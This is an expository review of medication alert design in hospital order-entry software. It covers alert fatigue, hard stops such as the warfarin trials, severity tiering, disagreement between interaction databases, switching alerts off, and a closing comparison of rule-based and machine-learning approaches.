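Ray and colleagues found only one working definition of alert fatigue in the 22 reviews they examined, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Alert counts measure a possible cause of fatigue but don't show whether anyone's attention has dropped. Only three of the 22 reviews reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

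Ray and colleagues also argue that the evidence usually cited for alert fatigue may count against it. If clinicians were just tired of alerts, they should override every type at a similar rate, and the most relevant type would have the most wrong overrides. In Nanji's outpatient study, override rates differed considerably by type. Interaction alerts had the highest rate of wrong overrides but not the highest override rate. Doctors may therefore have been judging the alerts and underestimating the interactions, perhaps because of how the alerts looked. If so, showing severity more clearly could help more than cutting the number of alerts, which might remove some valid ones.

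The intensive-care figures from Brigham and Women's support this argument. Staff using the same software overrode very few age alerts but every kidney alert that called for a dose change. If they had stopped paying attention to all alerts, they would not have treated the two kinds so differently.

But differences between types do not rule out habit, because doctors can form a habit of dismissing one type of alert. The doctors in Newton and colleagues' study typically said that they developed fatigue for specific types. With the kidney alerts, reasonable distrust seems to have turned into blanket dismissal. The distrust was reasonable because only about one in eight of the dose-change alerts should have appeared. Even so, these alerts are worth reading if the benefit of a correct one is more than eight times the effort of reading an alert, which seems likely when a correct alert could prevent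 an overdose.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained, statistically significant fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after adjusting for other influences. Justified overrides count as appropriate, so a hospital where doctors override only the 95 percent of alerts that are mistaken would have no fatigue by this measure. If reviewers judged 85 percent of responses appropriate in the first three months and 70 percent a year later, with similar alerts and patients, that would suggest fatigue even if the override rate had not changed.

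This measure is better than the override rate, though Ray and colleagues stress that nobody has tested it. It would be expensive because reviewers would have to keep checking samples of alerts against patients' charts. The baseline is also a problem, since doctors who learned to ignore alerts at their last hospital may already be fatigued when they start. Requiring a sustained decline would also miss fatigue that comes and goes, as when a doctor reads alerts on a quiet morning but clicks through them while covering several wards at night.

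## Interrupting or blocking the prescriber

When clinicians dismiss alerts too easily, a hospital can make the alerts harder to dismiss. The mildest alert is a line of text at the side of the screen, and the strongest blocks the order. But stronger alerts take more of the clinician's time and do more harm when they are wrong.

### Six levels of force

| Design | What the prescriber must do | Time it takes | How a prescriber can get round it |
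|---|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing | None, unless they read it | Not looking at it |
| Dismissible pop-up | Click to close it | A few seconds | Clicking without reading |
| Required reason | Pick or type a reason | Slightly longer | Choosing a vague reason |
| Password | Type their own password | Slightly longer | Typing it out of habit |
| Third-party approval | Get a pharmacist or specialist to agree, usually by phone | Minutes, plus the other person's time | Claiming an exception that needs no call |
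| Full block | Choose another treatment | As long as it takes to find one | Entering the order as a typed note, which the software may not check |

Researchers do not always use "hard stop" to mean the same thing. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for the last two designs in the table. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses it for any alert that the prescriber has to answer before moving on. A study that reports success with a "hard stop" may therefore have tested an alert that only required a response.

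Passive notices take the least time, but clinicians may never see them. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) built two versions of an alert recommending a drug for heart failure. One popped up during order entry, and the other appeared in a list at the side of the screen. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* describes how a team at UCSF tried to make a passive alert more visible by coloring it and putting it at the side of the operating-room screen, where anesthetists would see it without scrolling. The team decided against an interruptive alert because it might appear during an emergency.

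Each pop-up takes little time, but the time adds up in a large hospital. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a count of 53,106 interruptive alerts a month for inpatients at a large academic health system. These took clinicians about 71 hours in total, or just under five seconds each. Emergency physicians in another study took an average of seven seconds per alert, according to *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*. These figures exclude the time doctors need to refocus afterwards.

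Phone calls would take far more time. If each of the 53,106 alerts had required a three-minute call, clinicians would have spent about 2,700 hours a month on the phone, and the pharmacists who answered would have spent just as long. A hospital can require outside approval for only a small fraction of its alerts.

### Does forcing a response help?

The most direct test compared two alerts about prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a customized alert that they had to answer or the passive alert that came with the commercial order-entry system. The trial ran from August 2006 to December 2007.

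The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug after the alert. This happened after 114 of 464 customized alerts (25 percent) and 154 of 560 passive ones (28 percent). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 22 percent higher with the customized alert, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 31 percent lower to more than twice as high. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, but it does not support the idea that clinicians will heed a warning because they have to click on it.

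*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles on alerts that prescribers could override, excluding hard stops. About five in six of the systems interrupted prescribers with pop-ups. Some of these offered shortcuts, such as a button that reduced the dose, and others required a reason for an override. Neither feature appeared to make prescribers more likely to accept the alerts.

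The reviewers compared pop-ups with other designs using 22 studies in which researchers checked patients' charts for changes made after an alert, rather than just counting clicks. Prescribers accepted 39 percent of the advice in the 15 pop-up systems and 62 percent in the seven others. The difference was statistically significant, but it doesn't show that passive alerts work better than interruptive ones. In four of the seven alternatives, the software alerted a pharmacist, who then decided whether to contact the prescriber. Two others sent warnings by fax or mail, and in the last, the prescriber had to start the check.

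Hussain and colleagues suggest that prescribers listen to pharmacists partly because pharmacists are polite. Some of the pop-ups in their review used large red capitals and took several clicks and keystrokes to dismiss, which a doctor might find patronizing. They also give a simpler explanation, that pharmacists filter out the irrelevant warnings. If a pharmacist discards nine false alerts, the doctor gets a call only about the tenth, which matters. The four systems also covered matters such as antibiotic choice and doses for patients with poor kidney function, where alerts tend to be more useful than simple interaction warnings.

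Some evidence favors interruption. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* includes a before-and-after study at one hospital in which doctors accepted more interaction alerts when the alerts interrupted them. But according to the study, part of the improvement came from sorting the alerts by severity, so the effect of interruption alone is hard to isolate. The study also covered at most a few hundred alerts.

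Requiring a reason for overriding an alert may help the hospital more than the prescriber. Doctors in Leuven had to type a reason but still overrode most "very severe" alerts, though their reasons correctly pointed to the faulty time window behind the anticoagulant alerts. Menus can produce much less information. Nasuhara and colleagues found that nearly all doctors at the university hospital in Hokkaido chose "others" from the menu rather than a specific reason, such as an emergency or a planned dose change.

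### The near-hard stop for warfarin and an antibiotic

The strongest evidence on blocking comes from a second trial by Strom's group, which began the same month as the painkiller trial. It concerned the interaction between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic combination in the example at the start. Strom told Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, that this was "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

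Pharmacists at the university's hospital already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a test of a stronger measure. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals, almost all resident physicians, to either a new alert or the usual phone call.

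The new alert blocked the order with a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. To get past it, clinicians could call the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly affects people with weakened immune systems. The second option needed nobody else's approval, which made the alert a "nearly" hard stop. Although this was an obvious loophole, clinicians used it for only seven alerts.

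| | Near-hard stop | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who triggered an alert, or would have | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts, or orders that would have caused one | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

After adjustment, the odds of reordering the drug were 88 percent lower with the near-hard stop. Few changes to an alert have produced such a large difference in a randomized trial. Still, clinicians tried to reorder the drug within ten minutes after more than two fifths of these alerts. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the two groups still differed at the end of the trial.

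The ten-minute limit may have made the near-hard stop look better than it was. A pharmacist might phone an hour after the order and persuade the doctor to cancel it, but the cancellation could come too late to count. A doctor who gave up on a necessary drug would also be counted as a success. The researchers did not review what happened to the patients who received both drugs, so the trial can't show whether the block prevented any bleeding.

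The trial did show that blocking can delay treatment. Each month, the researchers looked for patients who had gone without a drug they needed. In the near-hard-stop group they found four out of 52, or about one in 13. One got the antibiotic three days late. Another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two got warfarin one day and three days late. The charts showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board judged the delays serious enough to end the trial after six months.

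The same board had at first questioned the trial's ethics for the opposite reason, because its members were so sure the alert would work that they thought it might be wrong to withhold it from the control group.

The wording of the alert may have contributed to the delays. It included an instruction to call the pharmacy if the doctor urgently needed the antibiotic. If the doctor was ordering warfarin for a patient already taking the antibiotic, the instruction was to stop the antibiotic so that the warfarin order would go through. A doctor whose patient needed both drugs might not have realized that calling the pharmacy would also work for warfarin. A clearer message could perhaps have prevented two of the four delays, though nobody tested one.

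After the trial, the hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists. Penn Medicine reported in 2010 that about 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs. Strom said this was sometimes warranted, for instance in patients with HIV.

### When another person has to approve the order

The trial's phone call was meant to be inconvenient, but a call can also inform the doctor if the person who answers explains the danger. At the Hokkaido hospital, doctors had to get the daily password for forbidden drug pairs from a pharmacist, who could explain the danger then. This made the system closer to third-party approval than to an ordinary password prompt.

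Doctors still overrode 65 percent of the distinct alerts, and Nasuhara and colleagues argue that these doctors must at least have known about the warning. That seems right, since phoning a pharmacist for the password takes deliberate effort. It is less certain that they heard a proper explanation, because the system recorded each password but not the conversation, and a busy pharmacist might have read out only the day's code.

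The researchers checked the records of patients whose doctors had overridden an alert, up to 28 months after the prescriptions, and found no harm from the interactions. With only 111 overrides, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 percent. But the result suggests that many of these "forbidden" pairs are acceptable for some patients. The pair doctors overrode most often, 35 times, was a statin with a fibrate, which are both drugs that lower blood fats. Blocking that pair completely would have forced doctors to change treatments that did no detectable harm.

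Doctors cancelled the other 59 orders. Some of these involved minor interactions, but four combined triazolam, a sleeping pill, with voriconazole, an antifungal, a combination the researchers considered high-risk. The study had no comparison group, so the doctors might have cancelled some of these orders after an ordinary pop-up. The researchers did not measure how long the calls took, but they warned that the password system could be too burdensome. They suggested switching off an alert once a doctor had overridden it for the same patient and drug pair.

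The burden was tolerable partly because the alerts were rare. The hospital logged only about one for every 185 prescriptions, even counting repeats. EHRIntelligence reports that Powers and colleagues found a similar explanation in one study they reviewed, where clinicians probably accepted hard stops because they rarely encountered them.

Outside prescribing, requiring a phone call can stop nearly every order that triggers an alert. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes Procop and colleagues' hard stop on repeats of more than 1,200 laboratory tests. Physicians who wanted a duplicate had to call the laboratory, and they did so for only 3 percent of the alerts. The block saved $183,586 in two years, but that figure excludes the physicians' time on the phone.

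The 3 percent override rate could mean that almost all the duplicates were unnecessary, which is plausible for a test someone has just ordered, or that physicians gave up on some tests they wanted because calling was too much trouble. A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that a hard stop is safe, and hospitals need to look for delayed or missing treatment, as the Pennsylvania researchers did.

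Powers and colleagues similarly concluded in their review, according to EHRIntelligence, that hard stops have an important role but need careful checks for harm, and that the clinicians who will use them should help design and test them. Hussain and colleagues cite the same review for cases in which hard stops kept patients from receiving potentially life-saving treatment in time.

### An objection to a decision already made

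Most interaction alerts appear only after the doctor enters an order. By then, the doctor has examined the patient, weighed the options, chosen a drug and perhaps told the patient about it. Accepting the alert means reversing that decision, while overriding it takes one click. Any system that critiques decisions has this disadvantage, because it needs a proposed decision to examine.

A late alert can also feel like criticism. Participants in the European workshop behind *On the alert* noted that alerts often annoy clinicians because they criticize a clinical decision. A note about the patient's kidney function would probably be less irritating if it appeared before the doctor had chosen a dose.

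Clinicians and managers at Brigham and Women's Hospital gave several examples of bad timing in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, which drew on 22 interviews. One manager described an alert that appears when a doctor is about to discharge a patient and reports that nobody acknowledged an important result five days earlier. The manager thought this was the wrong moment but said the better moments were already crowded with other alerts. A clinician complained that some alerts ask whether there is a problem and then leave the doctor to find the earlier screen and fix it. This clinician thought the alerts that worked best "bring up the order for you".

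For warnings that can wait, the clinicians suggested showing several together, or holding them until the afternoon, when they write their notes. One wanted to minimize an alert and come back to it. Hussain and colleagues cite aviation research suggesting that pilots accept alarms more often if the alarms are delayed until the pilots are less busy. But many prescribing alerts can't be delayed for long. A warning about an antibiotic, for example, has to arrive before the patient takes the first dose.

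Another option is to put the information on the ordering screen. The software could show a dose adjusted for the patient's age and kidney function as soon as the doctor selects the drug, instead of warning her about the dose she enters. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* applies this approach to repeated tests, using a visual aid on the ordering screen in place of a pop-up after the order. Its authors consider good usability more sustainable than making the wrong action difficult.

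However, a suggested dose turns the critic into a recommender. The doctor no longer has to undo a decision, but she may accept the suggestion without thinking, which was one of Miller's worries about recommenders in the 1980s. If the software has the wrong weight for the patient, the suggested dose will be wrong too, and the doctor will have no dose of her own to compare it with.

### Choosing and designing the interruption

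The clinicians interviewed at Brigham and Women's wanted alerts to be more forceful when the danger was greater, with hard stops for critical events and quieter alerts for the rest. One said that for a higher safety risk, "I'm fine with it being very prominent". The request is reasonable, although it comes from a small, self-selected group. The researchers initially emailed about 444 clinicians and interviewed 15, most of them residents.

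The hospital's managers explained why this match is hard to achieve. A pop-up is one of the easiest and cheapest alerts to build in their records software. Clinicians can reach the same information in a chart by many routes, so the designers cannot be sure anyone will come across a quieter notice. Safety staff worry that without an interruption "someone's going to miss it". Each new pop-up can look sensible when a committee considers it alone, even if clinicians already have far too many.

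In September 2024, New South Wales in Australia released a statewide guideline for making these choices. People who want an alert first consider whether software is the right solution to the problem. If it is, they use a flowchart to choose between a passive and an interruptive alert based on the level of risk, and they must state the alert's purpose on a form. Awad, Loveday and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a clinical decision support design guideline*, surveyed and interviewed people who might have used it. Of the 14 who answered the question, 11 agreed that the guideline met their expectations. One committee chair valued being able to refer to it when there were "12 people with strong opinions" in the room.

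The reception was favorable, but only ten people were interviewed, and nine of them were pharmacists. Awad and colleagues did not measure whether hospitals that followed the guideline had fewer alerts or whether clinicians responded to more of them. They call for future research to measure safety and effectiveness objectively.

Other guidance covers how alerts look. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* (2018) lists design principles and the flaws that result from breaking them. *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems* (2021) lets hospitals check their alerts against what is known about human attention and error.

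The way an alert is displayed does seem to matter. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* reports a study of 50,788 interaction alerts in which better display, including color and shape, was associated with almost five times the odds of acceptance. That study only compared existing systems, though, and hospitals that design their displays carefully may also choose their warnings carefully, which could explain some of the difference. A design that works for a rare alert may also fail if a hospital uses it for every alert. For one of the junior doctors in Newton's interviews, bright colors soon lost their effect.

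### When blocking is defensible

A block does harm when it stops an order that should go ahead. The rule may be wrong about the patient, as it usually was with Leuven's anticoagulant alerts, or the danger may be real but worth accepting, as when a patient on warfarin has an infection that only an interacting antibiotic will treat. Even a rule that is almost always right about the danger can therefore block many appropriate orders.

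The break-even formula for ordinary alerts, C / (B + C), also works for blocks, where B is the benefit of stopping a bad order and C is the harm of stopping a good one. Suppose B is 100 units. If blocking a good order delays treatment for days, C might be 50, and more than a third of blocked orders would have to be bad for the block to do more good than harm. If a pharmacist can approve a good order within minutes, C might be 5, and the threshold falls to about 5 percent. Faster approval can therefore make up for a less accurate rule, provided there are few enough calls for approval that someone can answer them promptly at any hour.

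Blocking is easiest to defend when the rule is almost always right, exceptions are rare, and doctors can get them approved quickly. The warfarin block met the first condition but not the other two. In an interview for HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom concluded that such alerts "should be used extremely judiciously". As an example of a justified alert, he gave one that stops a doctor from prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

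Extreme overdoses are another good candidate for a full block. A limit at several times the published maximum would probably have stopped the order for 39 antibiotic tablets at UCSF, and few if any patients could need that dose. Requiring a pharmacist's approval might have protected the boy less than a full block, because the pharmacist had dismissed the overdose warning too.

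## Severity tiers and switching alerts off

If only a few orders justify a block, a hospital has to decide how forcefully to present its other alerts. The usual method is tiering, or sorting alerts by severity and showing each level differently. A hospital can also switch off the alerts it considers least important. Both methods require someone to judge which interactions matter, and experts often disagree.

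### How a drug pair gets its level

Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, introduced a three-level system for drug interaction alerts in 2001. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes how the system worked and gives a count of its alerts over a year in 31 adult primary care practices. Brigham and Women's Hospital had built the list of interactions for its own use. When Partners extended the service to its other sites, a committee reviewed the list, assigned each interaction to a level and sought agreement from clinical leaders at the sites.

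| Level | Which drug pairs | What the prescriber sees | Example | Alerts in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life-threatening pairs that nobody should combine | A block that lifts only when the prescriber stops one of the drugs | Sildenafil (Viagra) with a nitrate for angina | 73 (0.4%) |
| 2 | Pairs with less potential for harm | A pop-up that the prescriber can override by giving a reason | Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | 3,770 (22.7%) |
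| 3 | Pairs with a lower hazard still | A message on the prescribing screen that needs no response | Warfarin with aspirin | 12,760 (76.9%) |

More than three quarters of the alerts therefore interrupted nobody. Many would not have justified an interruption, such as the 123 alerts about combining the statin atorvastatin with a ketoconazole shampoo. But level 3 also included alerts about warfarin with aspirin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding, although doctors sometimes prescribe it on purpose. Paterno did not measure whether level 3 messages changed anyone's prescribing, so the effect of making them passive is unknown.

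Clinicians accepted 46 percent of the level 2 alerts, stopping one of the two drugs each time. For warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, they accepted 110 of 260 alerts.

### Two hospitals with the same rules

Within Partners, Massachusetts General Hospital used tiers, while Brigham and Women's kept an older design in which every alert interrupted the prescriber, who could override any of them by typing a reason. Because both hospitals used the same interaction rules, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) could compare the two designs for inpatients in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*.

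Prescribers at the hospital with tiers accepted 100 percent of the most severe alerts because they could not override them. At the other hospital, where overriding was possible, prescribers accepted 34 percent. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide summarizing the results, labels the first figure "hard stop" and the second "not a hard stop".

The level 2 alerts allow a fairer comparison because prescribers at both hospitals could override them. Prescribers accepted 29 percent of these alerts at the hospital with tiers and 11 percent at the hospital without. The difference suggests that prescribers at the tiered hospital had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them.

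That explanation is plausible, but comparing one hospital with tiers to one without can't establish it, however many alerts the researchers counted. Any other difference between the hospitals, such as their patients, training or ordering screens, could have affected acceptance. Clinicians in the primary care practices accepted 46 percent of level 2 alerts under the same kind of tiers, 17 points more than the inpatient prescribers did. Acceptance can therefore differ between settings with similar tiers by about as much as the 18 points between the two hospitals.

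The comparison also can't show which part of the tiered design helped. Prescribers at Massachusetts General saw fewer interruptions, and they may also have taken pop-ups more seriously because they knew the system reserved them for the more dangerous pairs.

A later study by Wright, Aaron and colleagues, *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared one organization's outpatient alerts before and after a commercial record system replaced its older one. Interruptive interaction alerts became six times as common and less effective. This fits the fatigue explanation, although the new software also changed much else about how clinicians ordered drugs.

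### When most alerts are "high severity"

Severity made little difference in a much larger outpatient study. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) covers 233,537 alerts that 2,872 clinicians in three US states received from one electronic prescribing system over nine months of 2006. Clinicians accepted 10.4 percent of high-severity interaction alerts, 7.3 percent of moderate ones and 7.1 percent of low ones. *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (2003), an earlier study of five primary care practices, found almost the same result for high-severity alerts, with 89.4 percent overridden.

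One likely reason is that doctors learned little from a "high severity" label that appeared on most alerts. High-severity interactions produced 61.6 percent of all alerts in the three states, whereas at Partners level 1 produced 0.4 percent and levels 1 and 2 together produced 23 percent.

Clinicians also responded to differences that the severity grade did not reflect. Acceptance of high-severity alerts ranged from 2.2 to 43.1 percent depending on the drug classes involved. The odds that a clinician would accept an interaction alert were 97 percent lower if the patient had received the drug before. A patient who has taken two drugs together for a year without trouble is probably at less risk than one starting them today, but both get the same severity grade.

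Steven Waldren of the American Academy of Family Physicians suggested in *Doctors override most e-Rx safety alerts* (O'Reilly, 2009) that doctors could set some programs to show only the highest-severity alerts. By the article's counts, that setting would have removed 37 percent of the interaction alerts and left nearly 144,000. The acceptance rate would have risen only from 9.2 to 10.4 percent if clinicians responded to the remaining alerts as before. Stuart Levine of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices told O'Reilly that many organizations had gone much further and switched off decision support for their prescribers entirely.

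### Experts and databases disagree about severity

A more selective top tier needs criteria for choosing the drug pairs. In 2010, ONC commissioned a project to identify the interactions most worth an alert. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, reviewed 20 years of literature for the project and discussed the results with experts from hospitals, database suppliers and regulators. The experts chose five criteria:

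- the severity of the possible harm
- its probability
- the clinical implications, including how much work the interaction takes to manage
- the patient's characteristics
- the strength of the evidence

The panelists considered probability as important as severity but harder to judge without knowing the patient. Some antibiotics, for instance, interact with mineral supplements only if the patient takes them too close together. One panelist argued that an interaction should get a higher severity grade when the drug has an easy alternative, because then there is less reason to accept the risk. On that view, a grade depends partly on the treatment options and could change when a new drug comes on the market.

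According to InformationWeek's *Medication Alert Fatigue Is Curable*, the project also produced a list of 15 interactions that should always trigger an alert, drawn from the Partners database, commercial databases and research papers. The list did not lead to uniform practice. *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records* describes tests with simulated orders in 19 systems at 13 US sites. On average, 69 percent of the high-priority pairs produced an alert. Some systems interrupted the prescriber for a pair for which others showed only a passive alert, even when the software came from the same company.

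Fierce Healthcare reported that researchers found 4,077 drug pairs behind 158,794 alerts at an academic medical center over six months. They asked an expert panel to assess the 49 most frequent pairs, and the panel thought the alerts for 33 of them could safely become passive, meaning they would no longer interrupt anyone. Those 33 were fewer than 1 percent of the drug pairs but produced 36 percent of the alerts.

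One of the panel's examples was niacin with a statin. Partners had put that pair at level 2, where its alert interrupted clinicians 277 times in a year. They accepted 39 percent of the alerts. Either the Partners committee had graded the pair too high, or the panel would have silenced a warning that clinicians often acted on. The acceptance rate doesn't show which, because clinicians may stop a useful drug on weak grounds.

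Clinicians accepted 63 percent of the Partners alerts about prescribing the painkiller tramadol with the muscle relaxant cyclobenzaprine, one of the highest rates for any common level 2 alert. Paterno found that one reference rated the interaction "major" because of a risk of seizures, while another listed no interaction.

Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, measured such disagreement more systematically. They entered 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates into the databases Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. Together the databases identified 1,143 interacting pairs, of which 799 (70 percent) appeared in only one database and 107 appeared in all three.

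The databases gave the same severity rating to 39 of those 107 pairs. Kappa was 0.16, not far above chance. Their advice on managing the interactions agreed even less, with a kappa of 0.06.

| | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs rated "major", of the 107 in all three | 65 (60.7%) | 17 (15.9%) | 24 (22.4%) |
| Amiodarone with clopidogrel | Major: avoid | Minor: no action | Moderate: monitor |
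| Atorvastatin with dabigatran | Major: avoid | Minor: no action | Minor: no action |
| Apixaban with aspirin | Major: monitor | Major: monitor | Major: monitor |

A hospital that interrupted prescribers only for "major" interactions would therefore interrupt them for 65 of these pairs if it used one database and 17 if it used another. Its choice of database supplier could affect the number of interruptions more than its choice of tiers.

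Shareef and colleagues had to translate each database's terms into shared categories, which may have created some of the disagreement. For example, they counted "monitor" and "use with caution" as different advice, though a doctor might respond to both in the same way. They also did not check whether any patient came to harm, so their comparison can't show which database was most accurate. Still, wording alone can't explain a difference as large as that between "avoid" and "no action".

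### Removing a whole grade of alerts

Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, went further than making alerts passive. On January 22, 2014, it switched off all interaction alerts graded "intermediate" in its database and kept those graded "severe". The hospital hoped that prescribers would accept more of the remaining interaction alerts and pay more attention to other kinds of alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after it.

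Many orders triggered several alerts, and a prescriber who erased such an order might have been responding to any of them. The last three rows of the table therefore count only orders that triggered a single alert.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medication orders | 241,915 | 245,757 |
| Orders that triggered an alert | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| Of those, orders the prescriber erased | 5.3% | 7.4% |
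| Interaction alerts accepted | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Allergy alerts accepted | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |
| Duplicate-drug alerts accepted | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, from 2.1 to 3.9 percent, but prescribers may not have paid any more attention to them. The "before" figure combines intermediate and severe alerts, because the researchers could not separate them. If prescribers had always accepted 3.9 percent of severe alerts, and severe alerts were about as common before the change as after it, then they had been accepting about 1.5 percent of intermediate alerts. Removing the intermediate alerts would then have raised the average to 3.9 percent without any change in prescribers' behavior. The researchers acknowledge that they might have found no difference if they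 had been able to compare severe alerts alone.

Judging by the percentages, prescribers erased about 3,300 orders in response to alerts before the change and 2,900 after it, so the number of accepted alerts fell. Among orders with a single interaction alert, acceptances fell by 223 and overrides by about 14,500, or 65 fewer overrides for each acceptance lost. That could be a very good result if most of the lost acceptances would have been needless changes of treatment, but a poor one if several would have prevented serious bleeding. The researchers did not measure harm to patients and could not tell whether a prescriber who erased an order entered it again later.

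Acceptance of other alerts did not rise as hoped. It stayed the same for duplicate-drug alerts and fell slightly for allergy alerts. This is evidence against a simple version of the overload explanation, in which any reduction in alerts frees attention for the rest. However, prescribers still got an alert on about one order in six, most often for a duplicate drug. The alerts also looked the same as before. When one order triggered several, they appeared in one window in the same font and color, and the prescriber had to click "Details" to see how severe an interaction was.

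The Bayview researchers cite two earlier studies in which hospitals reduced the number of alerts, but the percentage that clinicians accepted did not change.

### Which alerts can a hospital safely switch off?

Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) found "limited opportunities" for safely turning off frequently overridden drug alerts, even though these are the obvious candidates for removal. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, they showed such alerts to 18 physicians and 6 pharmacists at a Dutch hospital. They asked each person whether the hospital could switch the alert off for everyone without making patients less safe, and why.

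The official severity grades were little help in choosing which alerts to turn off. According to the Bayview researchers, the Dutch study found no correlation between an alert's severity and the number of people who thought it safe to remove. Van der Sijs and colleagues also questioned some of the reasons people gave for suppressing alerts. Familiarity, for example, would be a weak reason to remove an alert across a whole hospital, because a surgical resident who seldom prescribes a common heart drug might need the warning even if a cardiologist does not.

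A narrower rule can also miss patients. The Bayview researchers describe another study, of a type of alert common in Leuven, which warns about drugs that lengthen the QT interval on a heart tracing. Limiting the alerts to drugs that obviously have this effect would not have made the remaining alerts more accurate, and they would have identified fewer than half of the patients at risk of a dangerous rhythm.

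These findings are a strong objection to removing alerts by grade or override rate alone. In Leuven, the anticoagulant alert would have been an early candidate for removal, although it occasionally warned of a real and serious danger. But a hospital doesn't have to keep every alert as it is. Van der Sijs and colleagues suggested rewriting alert texts, tailoring alerts to the clinician's specialty, and making some alerts passive as long as the patient's test results stay within limits.

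The work is also more manageable than the size of the databases suggests. van der Sijs, Mulder and van Gelder found that the 20 most frequently overridden interactions at a Dutch hospital accounted for 76 percent of all its interaction overrides. A committee could examine 20 rules one at a time. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* describes a review that identified 14 ways to refine alerts and only four alerts to switch off. Together, these changes would eliminate an estimated 32 percent of the irrelevant alerts.

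Reviewing each rule can also reveal faults that an override rate would not explain. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives examples other than interaction checks. One alert prompts clinicians to verify the medicines a patient took at home, but it appears too early if a doctor opens the task before the pharmacist has finished. A suicide-risk alert relies on an old entry in the patient's problem list, such as depression, instead of the reason for admission. Switching off either alert would remove a useful check because of a fault that the hospital could probably repair.

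Reviewers can use override reasons to find faulty rules, as they did in Leuven. In a study of these reasons, Wright and colleagues found that many clinicians called the alert inaccurate. Others gave reasons unrelated to drug interactions, and some left the matter to another person, who often could not see the note. At Partners, clinicians overrode the tramadol alert 27 times with the reason "will adjust dose as recommended", although the alert recommended no dose. Reviewers therefore need to read a sample of charts before they change a rule.

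The hospital should also record its own reasons for each change. If a committee makes an alert passive because nearly every patient already gets the right blood test, later committees will know to reconsider the change if testing becomes less common. Phansalkar and colleagues advise periodic review because the evidence on an interaction can change, and they note that a committee may have to re-examine its choices every time the supplier updates the database. Many small hospitals lack the staff for this. The Bayview researchers think national recommendations would help them, and they generally advise moving more gradually than their own hospital did.

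Removing an alert makes it harder to check whether removing it was right, because the log no longer records when the two drugs are prescribed together. A hospital could avoid this by having the software keep checking for the pair without showing the alert. A pharmacist could then read some of the charts every few months, and the committee could restore the alert if patients were being harmed.

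## Patient-specific rules, machine learning and language models

A severity grade belongs to a pair of drugs, so the alert is the same for every patient who takes both. Hospitals can instead tailor alerts to the patient by writing rules that use test results and medical history, or by training a statistical model on past records or overrides. They can also have a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, process the clinician's notes and comment on the plan.

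| Method | Input | How the software decides | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-specific rule | Doses, test results, age, diagnoses | It follows a decision tree that experts wrote | A missing test result leads to the wrong branch |
| Unusual-order model | Records of past patients | It estimates how often clinicians did the same for similar patients | It flags rare but correct treatment and misses common mistakes |
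| Override model | The log of past alerts and responses | It hides alerts that clinicians would probably override | It copies clinicians' mistakes |
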